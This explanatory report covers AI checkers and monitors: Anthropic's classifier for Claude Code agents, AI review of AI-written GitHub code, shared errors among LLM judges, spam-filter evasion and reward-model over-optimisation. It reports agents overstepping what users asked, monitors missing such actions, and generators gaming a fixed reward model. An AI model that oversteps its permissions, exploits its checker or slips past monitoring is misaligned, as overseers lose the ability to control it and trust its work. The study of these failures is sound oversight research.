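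Because so much is hidden from the checker, it may be unable to tell whether an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" looked up the right job or made up the ID. But when Anthropic showed the checker everything, the checker became worse at catching agents that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that the shorter record is easier to judge.

The checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is meant to block too much. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, where the same model reasons more carefully.

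| Anthropic's test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone would. If Anthropic had used only the first stage, users would have faced about twenty times as many wrongful refusals, and some would presumably have switched the checker off.

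Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Those cases are harder than the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 testers, where the checker caught 89%.

Auto-review refused 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic examples of agents going too far, but the two companies used different tests, so this doesn't show which checker is better. Anthropic says that someone who carefully reads every request might lose some safety by switching to auto mode. It recommends the mode mainly for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks.

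That advice became harder to reconcile with the product as auto mode spread. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March and made it available to all Claude Code users in July. According to Mboizi's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (2026), it was due to become the default for Pro, Max and Team users on August 14. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic justifies the default with its later finding that the checker catches far more than people do. That finding holds for the average tester but may not hold for the most careful users, who get the same default.

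A person or a program still has to review code before it goes live, because an agent can write a security hole into a project file without leaving the sandbox or triggering Anthropic's checker.

### Who reviews AI-written code on GitHub?

Most of the evidence from outside these companies comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. GitHub calls a proposed change a pull request.

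Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

The same study gives a good reason to doubt that programmers approve AI-written code without checking it. In projects where the researchers had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 71% of the AI-written ones got a review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. People took part in about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. Across the other projects, 74% of AI-written pull requests had no recorded review, but some of these projects may have only one active programmer, with no colleague to ask. Review rates therefore seem to depend more on the project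 than on whether an AI wrote the code.

The content of people's comments did differ. In the projects with both kinds of code, about 26% of human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. A count of comments can therefore exaggerate how much people are evaluating the code.

It can also miss people who evaluate the code and leave no comment. If a programmer spent an hour reading a pull request, found nothing wrong and merged it without commenting, Duma and colleagues would have to count that as no review.

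Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched a much larger collection. They identified 2.8 million AI-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, including 4,773 where both happened. The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 82,000 in the third.

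The finding that AI mostly reviews its own work largely reflects GitHub's Copilot, which accounts for 80% of the same-product reviews. When AI reviewed code from Anthropic's Claude Code or from Cursor, another coding tool, the reviewer was almost always a different product. The same product also doesn't necessarily mean the same model, since one product can run several models and different products can share one.

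Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not collect human reviews, so any number of their 248,641 pull requests, in which an AI reviewed AI-written code, may also have had a careful human reviewer. Their 8.8% figure is also uncertain, because they could identify AI tools only by the traces the tools leave. In the popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, about 35% of AI-written pull requests had an AI review.

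Human review of AI-written code may even be increasing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined only accepted pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written ones had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code. Perhaps programmers trusted the agents at first and then became more cautious.

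But that result depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of the AI-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had told the agent to write them, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no reviewer except their author. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who used the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Neither description quite fits, because the developer is reading unfamiliar code, as a colleague would, but has already decided what it should do and wants the job finished.

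### Should mandatory human review end?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most changes. Human reviewers often miss deep errors in logic, while an AI agent can read the whole project, run the tests and give every change the same attention. Human review is even weaker for AI-written code, which looks polished and passes its tests, so people approve it without making the effort needed to find its errors. Review also takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations and can delay a change by days.

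Monperrus argues that human review eventually stops being worth the money, because AI reviewers leave fewer bugs that only a person would catch as they improve, while human review costs as much as before. Monperrus believes this has already happened for routine work, including bug fixes and small new features. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

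The reasoning about costs is sound, but whether human review has already stopped being worthwhile depends on how many bugs only people would catch, which Monperrus has not measured. Much of the paper's evidence concerns agents that fix reported problems. That is easier than review in one important respect, because the problem has already been found, while a reviewer has to notice it unprompted. In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus leaves a direct comparison of AI and human reviewers to future research, and says that without one "claims about agent superiority or inferiority rest on proxy evidence". It's hard to see how Monperrus can also be confident that human review is no longer worthwhile.

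Reviewers also do more than find bugs. Monperrus cites two studies of Microsoft, by Bacchelli and Bird and by Czerwonka and colleagues, as evidence that human reviewers seldom find deep errors. But according to Monperrus's own summary, the second study found that review was valuable mainly because it spread knowledge and kept code easy to maintain. If so, an AI that finds more bugs could replace a less important part of the reviewer's job.

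Monperrus answers that an agent can explain any change on request, probably better than a busy colleague would. That may well be true, but an explanation helps only if somebody reads it, and mandatory review gives people a reason to read code before they need to understand it. When a service fails at night, a team is better off if two people already know how it works. Monperrus accepts that some informal learning would disappear and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring, though these would use up some of the time saved.

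Agarwal and colleagues found the same worry among programmers when they analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions. Many described what the researchers call comprehension debt, which builds up when a team merges code that none of its members really understands. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." The study shows what these programmers believe, but it doesn't measure how much harm comprehension debt has done. Its evidence also comes from people keen enough to write about AI, including some who sell it.

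Responsibility is a related concern. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change for 29.3% of them, compared with 14.6% for a human-written change. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one.

People may not be as strict as they say. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept small code revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which supports Monperrus's suspicion that human review often provides little assurance.

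Keeping people responsible for code that AI reviews can also create extra work. Respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected to have to "review the AI review" as well as the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests shifting more of the work to people who submit AI-generated code by asking them for evidence that they understand it, have tested it and will maintain it. That could save reviewers time while keeping them involved, but it would also take away some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

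The case for ending human review is strongest for the kind of changes RADAR handles. Programmers learn little from reading a colleague's deletion of unused code, and Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable for such changes, though they warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more. But reading new features and bug fixes is one of the main ways programmers learn how a system works and why it works that way. Monperrus would end human review for many of these changes too, but the evidence doesn't yet support that.

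A good study of the switch to AI review would randomly choose some teams to stop reviewing routine changes, wait a year, and then measure how long each team takes to repair a serious fault in code that an AI wrote and only an AI reviewed. Counting bugs for a few weeks after the switch wouldn't be enough, because a team can rely on what it already knows for some time.

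## What new kinds of failure does an AI checker bring?

An AI review of AI-written code helps only if it catches faults that the model that wrote the code missed. Two models trained on much of the same text may well miss the same faults. Shared errors, which are mistakes that two systems make on the same items more often than chance would predict, are the best-studied failure of AI checkers. An AI checker can also repeat one mistake on every similar case, lack the context it needs, or change its verdict because of irrelevant details in the text it reads. People fail in all of these ways too, though not always on the same items or at the same scale.

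### How often do two checkers miss the same fault?

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 1% of faults get through (10% of 10%). If they miss exactly the same faults, the second checker adds nothing and 10% still get through.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between, depending on the correlation between their errors, ρ. It is 0 when a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, and 1 when their misses coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of faults that both miss, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates:

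*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The term before the plus sign is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from shared errors. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.25:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.0225 = 3.25%

Even a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the number of faults that get through. The table applies the formula to the imaginary platform that receives 5,000 harmful items a day.

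| Correlation between the checkers' errors | Both miss | Harmful items let through a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 50 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 163 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 275 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 500 |

Even without knowing the correlation, we can put limits on the overlap:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ share both miss ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

Two checkers can't share more misses than the better one makes. If one misses 10% of faults and the other 5%, at most 5% get past both, compared with 0.5% if their errors are independent. The checkers may share no misses at all unless their miss rates add up to more than 100%. If they miss 60% and 70% of faults, at least 30% must get past both.

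A second checker also raises false alarms of its own. If each checker independently flags 1% of harmless items by mistake, and the platform blocks whatever either one flags, daily false alarms would rise from 9,950 to about 19,800. The worst checker to add is therefore one that misses the same harmful items as the first but raises different false alarms.

A checker that misses most problems adds little to a second checker, even if their misses are barely correlated. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the AI checker's works out to only about 0.09. The testers still caught hardly any of the commands that the AI checker missed, because they approved most commands.

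With three or more checkers, the correlation between every pair isn't enough to work out how many faults they will all miss. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults and any two both miss 3.25%, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 3.25%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes an especially unhelpful case, in which some items defeat every model and the models otherwise fail independently. In this example, about 2.7% of faults would have to be invisible to every checker. A third checker would then cut the faults that get through from 3.25% to 2.74%, and adding more could never cut them below about 2.7%.

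### Different models, same wrong answers

Measuring shared errors is harder than counting how often two models agree, because two good models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that subtracts this expected agreement:

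(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA score is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Unlike some earlier measures, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It can also use the probability a model gives each option instead of only its final choice.

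Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more of the same mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions didn't seem to explain much of the increase.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a larger study of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many errors even when their companies and designs differed.

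Better models can still let fewer faults through together, because in the formula a fall in the miss rates can easily outweigh a rise in correlation. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults with a correlation of 0.25, 3.25% of faults get past both. If they each miss 3% with a correlation of 0.5, about 1.5% do. But the second checker helps less in the stronger pair, where it catches only about half of what the first misses, compared with about two-thirds in the weaker pair.

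Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions and from models that are now old. Multiple choice probably understates how often all models fail on the same question, because a weak model can guess correctly. Chen tested a large group of models on the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, but without them, all the models failed on 10 questions.

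### Do AI judges favour models like themselves?

An LLM that grades other models' answers is often called a judge. Goel and colleagues had nine judges use only their own knowledge to mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The same models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to calculate CAPA scores and measure true accuracy.

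Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. More accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, but a correlation between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

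This pattern may come from shared mistakes rather than favouritism. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model, and similar models give that answer more often. Kim and colleagues showed the effect by marking models against another model's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own were wrong. A company that checks its newest code-writing model with an older one should therefore expect false alarms on some of the new model's best work.

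There is also some evidence that AI judges prefer familiar writing. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. Each family's answers got more support from a judge in that family than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The difference remained after controlling for quality, including with blind ratings by people.

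Whether a model favours its own answers is less certain. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names would not remove it. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and excluding two judges whose inflated scores barely distinguished good work from bad.

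Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measure self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge often can't recognise a wrong answer to a question it got wrong itself. The study compared how often judges voted for their own bad answers and for equally bad answers from other models. With this comparison, about half the self-preference results it reproduced from earlier studies were no longer statistically significant.

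After that correction, many judges no longer show bias towards their own output, but they are no better at checking it. If a model can't detect a bug in its own code, the bug gets through whether or not the model is biased. The risk is greatest when one product both writes and reviews code, as GitHub's Copilot often does.

### Does reading a model's internal states give a more independent check?

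Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the claim, rather than asking the model directly. Those numbers may contain information that the model's answer leaves out, so probes trained on two different models might make different mistakes even when the models' answers are wrong about the same claims.

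Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. They adjusted the answers so that each model said "true" as often as its probe did. Otherwise, a model that said "true" to nearly everything would have looked worse for that reason alone.

| Share of false claims | Models' answers | Probes |
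|---|---|---|
| Both accept, expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Both accept, added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Both accept, total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Probes, which read internal states, cut the shared misses by about a third, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than errors in the answers, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25. When the better of two probes was wrong, the other disagreed with it only about 40% of the time.

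Some of the improvement in accuracy may also come from training, because the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples but took the models' answers as they were. The models judged fixed statements, not each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may overlap more when models judge each other's work.

### The same mistake every time

Suppose 100 people post the same harmless slang phrase, and each human moderator has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a threat. Many moderators sharing the work will wrongly remove about 10 of the posts. An AI checker that misreads the phrase may remove all 100. Its overall error rate could still be no higher than the moderators', since it may get nine other phrases right every time, but its mistakes all fall on people who use that one phrase, and appealing to the same checker won't help them. Wage averaging in Michigan and Australia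 concentrated errors in this way on large numbers of people with irregular work.

Even a competitor's system can make many of the same mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for recognising speech, emotions in faces and the sentiment of text. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misunderstood the same recording 2.7% of the time, but this happened 12.9% of the time.

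Improvements were mostly on cases that at least one competitor already got right. When one company's system improved, only about 10% of its gains were on items that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Shared training data is one likely reason the systems' errors overlap. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably makes different systems fail the same people, but its results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed.

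Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate for each organisation that uses it. If every employer relies on one ranking, none of them benefits from another employer's independent look at a candidate.

But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people have exaggerated the danger. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one no matter how many algorithms employers use. A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because its effects can be traced to one ranking.

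Their point about jobs doesn't carry over well to most checking, because a social network has no fixed number of posts to allow and a bank can approve every payment that looks safe. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if everyone uses the same fixed threshold, an applicant has a better chance with several different algorithms than with one. The same should apply to an honest customer whose card one bank's model wrongly declines. It also applies to a fraudster, who needs only one bank to approve a payment, so variety among checkers reduces repeated false alarms but causes more misses.

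Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that a single system stops learning. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone shared the same records, the group more often ended up wrong about which option was better, because an unlucky start could put everyone off the better one. Separate groups sometimes made different choices and so learned more. Fraud models have a similar problem, since a bank learns little about payments it always declines. If several banks use different models, at least one may approve such payments and discover that they are legitimate.

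### When the deciding fact is missing

"I'm going to kill you" may be a threat from a stranger or a joke between friends. Suppose a checker sees only the words of 100 identical posts, 30 of which are real threats. It can remove them all and take down 70 jokes, or leave them all up and miss 30 threats. A more capable model that sees only the words faces the same choice, because they don't show whether the people involved are friends.

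Asking another model won't help if it is given the same words. Two well-designed checkers would both make the less harmful mistake, and they would make it on exactly the same posts. Missing context can therefore also cause shared errors, even in models with nothing else in common. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring algorithms, which often work from the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles.

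The remedy is to give the checker the missing facts, such as who sent the message and how the two people usually talk. That is why OpenAI's code reviewer can search the whole project. But giving a checker access to private messages reduces people's privacy, and more information can make a checker worse, as Anthropic found with its own.

### Text that changes its own verdict

An LLM receives its rules and the material it is judging as a single stretch of text, with no firm barrier between them, whereas a human moderator can easily tell the two apart. Anything in the material can therefore affect the verdict, whether or not anyone intends it, including wording that has nothing to do with whether the item breaks a rule.

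Awuni and colleagues measured two such influences. They showed their judges every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and 55% of the time the judge changed its choice. A judge choosing at random would do so only half the time, so the order must have been affecting the verdicts. The judges chose whichever answer came first 78% of the time.

The other influence was familiarity. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per word fragment, and judges tended to prefer predictable text. Accounting for this reduced the advantage of same-family answers by 61%. The analysis can't prove that predictability caused the preference, but it suggests that familiar-looking work may pass more easily than it should.

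These were small or medium-sized models from 2024, and current ones may be more consistent. Order also can't influence a checker that looks at one item at a time. If a checker must compare items, its operator can run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as ties, though this discards any real preference the checker had. Operators can also hide text that the checker doesn't need, which is partly why Anthropic's checker never receives the coding agent's explanations.

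### How much does a mixed panel gain?

An obvious response to shared errors is to have several models from different companies vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families. Three of the four tasks required the judges to reason about how short pieces of text relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another. In the fourth, they chose the better of two answers.

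| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation fits the story? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli measures the problem in effective votes, the number of independent judges that would provide the same information. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, this number is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*). The average correlation on the first task was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

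The comparison with the best judge understates the panel's value a little, because an operator needs ground truth to know which judge is best. On the first task the nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Disagreement among the judges could also be a good way to decide what to escalate. The majority was wrong on 37% of the items the judges disagreed about, compared with 9% of those they all agreed on. The disputed items included about 90% of the panel's errors, but sending them all to a person would have meant reviewing 68% of the items, although Kohli had deliberately included many ambiguous ones.

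Other panels have done better. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judges, made by giving several models different instructions, to check product labels for online shops. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but still beat each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions.

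Chen's results suggest that voting among different models is worthwhile when the models are about equally good. In that case, it beat a vote among repeated answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. But across every possible trio from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate on hard questions than the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

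Gorbett and colleagues found even less benefit from mixing families. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some pairs shared almost no misses and others shared 29%, so an operator would do better to test a particular pair than to assume that models from different companies miss different things.

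All of these panels voted or looked for agreement on an answer. A safety check can instead block an item if any member flags it, which stops strong models from being outvoted. This would catch more harmful items than a majority vote but raise more false alarms, and it would still let through whatever every member misses.

### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

Chen also gave 18 models 63 difficult programming problems. All 18 failed on five of them, about 8%, though with so few problems the true rate could be from 3% to 18%. No correct program existed among the models' answers to those five, so no vote could have selected one. Chen found the faults by running the programs against a large set of tests.

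A test can catch a mistake that every model in a panel would make. This protection is weaker if an AI writes both the code and its tests. If a model writes code that wrongly applies a discount after tax, the test it writes will probably expect the same wrong result. Tests written before the change, or by someone who hasn't seen the new code, are more independent.

It's hard to say how much tests help an AI reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer improved when it gained both the ability to run code and access to the whole project, so either change could explain the improvement. A fair trial would give two copies of a reviewer the same access to the project and let only one run code.

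Simple logic can provide another outside check. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and people can see this without knowing which claim is true. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Models that rarely contradict themselves make mostly this kind of error, so the check helps least with these models, which are the ones an operator would prefer to use as checkers.

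Moderation and fraud detection have few tests as clear as whether a program crashes. The closest equivalent is evidence from outside the post or payment being checked, such as a customer confirming that a payment was genuine or a politician saying that a video is fake.

### People share errors too

Hedden and Raghavan point out that human errors are also correlated. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. If a panel of nine people were also worth only two independent votes, an AI panel worth two would look less disappointing.

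Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 skin images, using biopsies to establish which growths were cancerous. The dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. However, the models' shared failures were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin, where the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict. On the lightest skin, they failed together slightly less often than predicted. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. Two doctors and two models are too few to show which group's errors are generally more independent.

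Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three text tasks, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. But the estimate treats the people who supplied the labels as interchangeable, which could hide groups who make the same mistakes. It also takes the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so an error that most of them shared would be counted as correct.

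For an operator who already has an AI checker, the more useful comparison is between adding a person and adding another model. A person's errors may be more independent of the checker's, but the person still has to be accurate enough to catch what the checker misses. People were accurate enough for some deepfakes but mostly not for Anthropic's planted commands, where testers stopped only 6 of those the checker missed. Another model that missed 11% of the commands, as the checker did, would have caught more than 6 of them unless its errors had a correlation above about 0.94 with the checker's.

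## How do the checker and the thing it checks change each other?

A checker affects what people and models produce, so its error rates on last year's items may not hold for this year's. Spammers and fraudsters change their behaviour once a checker stops them. A model trained on a checker's score learns to produce whatever the checker approves, even if the work is bad. When one model both writes and checks, each new version changes both the work and the checking.

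### Spammers and fraudsters respond

Early spam filters worked well until spammers found out what they looked for. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game in which both sides have costs. The filter's operator loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks an honest message. In other fields, such as counter-terrorism, the operator may also pay heavily for each piece of information the checker uses. The spammer gains when a message gets through but pays for every alteration, partly because a heavily altered message sells less. Disguising a message is therefore worthwhile only if:

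cost of the alterations < gain if the message gets through − gain if the filter blocks it

So a filter that can be fooled can still succeed, as long as fooling it costs the spammer more than a delivered message is worth. In the experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 units to the spammer and each altered word cost one.

| Filter and spam | Spam missed, out of 481 | Honest messages blocked, out of 2,412 |
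|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects alterations, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

The ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The filter designed to account for alterations recovered completely, because a spammer who always picks the easiest disguise is predictable. For each innocent-looking message, this filter adds up the probabilities of the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. It also stopped blocking honest mail. Spammers in this game rarely send obvious spam undisguised, so a message that looks like obvious spam is probably honest.

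This recovery is close to a best case because the filter was given the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer assumed the old filter was still in place. When Dalvi and colleagues limited the spammer to changes that kept a message's meaning, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved one still missed 164.

In a repeated version of the game, the spammer and the filter kept responding to each other and never reached a stable state. The spammer copied features that the filter associated with honest mail, and the filter stopped counting them as evidence of honest mail. The spammer then dropped those features, which made them a sign of honest mail again. As this cycle repeated, the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

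Drift is a change over time in the items being checked that makes a trained checker less accurate. Its cause often has nothing to do with the checker, as when shoppers buy different things in December. Dalvi and colleagues imitated this kind of change by training filters on one collection of email and testing them on another, which made the results only slightly worse. Deliberate adaptation worsened the results far more. Retraining on recent examples, the usual remedy for drift, is less reliable against an opponent, who can adapt to the retrained checker too.

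Payment fraud has changed in ways that fit this model. In France, it has shifted towards scams that card checks do little to stop, and in the UK, card frauds have become smaller but more numerous. Fraudsters may be accepting smaller gains in exchange for a better chance that each payment is approved.

Neither trend proves that fraudsters adapted to the checks. The average loss would also fall if banks blocked stolen cards sooner, and scams may have grown because they became easier to carry out. To measure adaptation, a bank could run a second, differently built model that scores payments without blocking any. Changes in shopping would make both models less accurate, but fraudsters would get feedback only from the live one. If the live model's recall fell much faster, adaptation would be the likely reason. To measure that recall, the bank would again have to approve a small random sample of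 the payments the live model would otherwise decline.

Chargebacks arrive late, so a new kind of fraud may be profitable for some time before the bank has enough examples to retrain its model.

### When a model trains against its checker

Fraudsters usually have to guess what a checker wants. A model in training can get a score for every attempt, often millions of times.

Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, make a contest of this kind the whole method of training. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. A second network, the discriminator, looks at real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator so that its images score higher. For any particular image, the best estimate the discriminator can make is:

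frequency among real images ÷ (frequency among real images + frequency among generated images)

This assumes that the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated images. If the generator produced each image exactly as often as it occurs in reality, the estimate would always be ½, and the discriminator would do no better than chance. StyleGAN, which made the faces in some of the human training studies, belongs to this family.

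This method is meant to end with the checker unable to tell generated images from real ones. The checker also keeps learning, and the real images give it a reliable ground truth. Problems arise when a checker stays fixed and only approximates what people want.

Chatbots often train against such a checker, called a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a generator is trained more and more to raise its score from a reward model. Hiring people to judge all the answers would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as an answer's true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test the smaller reward models that served as checkers.

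The generator could pursue approval in two ways. In best-of-*n*, it writes *n* answers and the checker picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the generator towards answers that score well. Gao and colleagues measured how far either method moved the generator's behaviour from its starting point, using a distance *d*, the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. True quality followed these formulas:

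best-of-*n*: *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how much the checker's guidance helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its mistakes outweigh that help. Both depend on the checker. With best-of-*n*, true quality peaks at *d* = α ÷ (2β) and then falls. At twice that distance, the answers are no better than at the start. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

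| Answers the checker chooses from | Distance *d* | True quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

A checker that picks the highest-scoring of a million answers ends up with a worse one than if it had picked from a hundred, even though the winner's score is higher. The larger set is likely to include some answers that the checker badly overrates, and it picks one of those. This is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues settled on their formula for this kind of selection, known as best-of-*n*, using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

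Larger checkers and more training data delayed or reduced the damage. Checkers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a generator with 6 billion parameters exploited the checker no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true quality peaked at almost the same distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that learn directly from people's preferences, with no separate reward model. In slides for a course on this kind of training, Lambert describes runs that look healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while the model's results on other tests peak and then decline.

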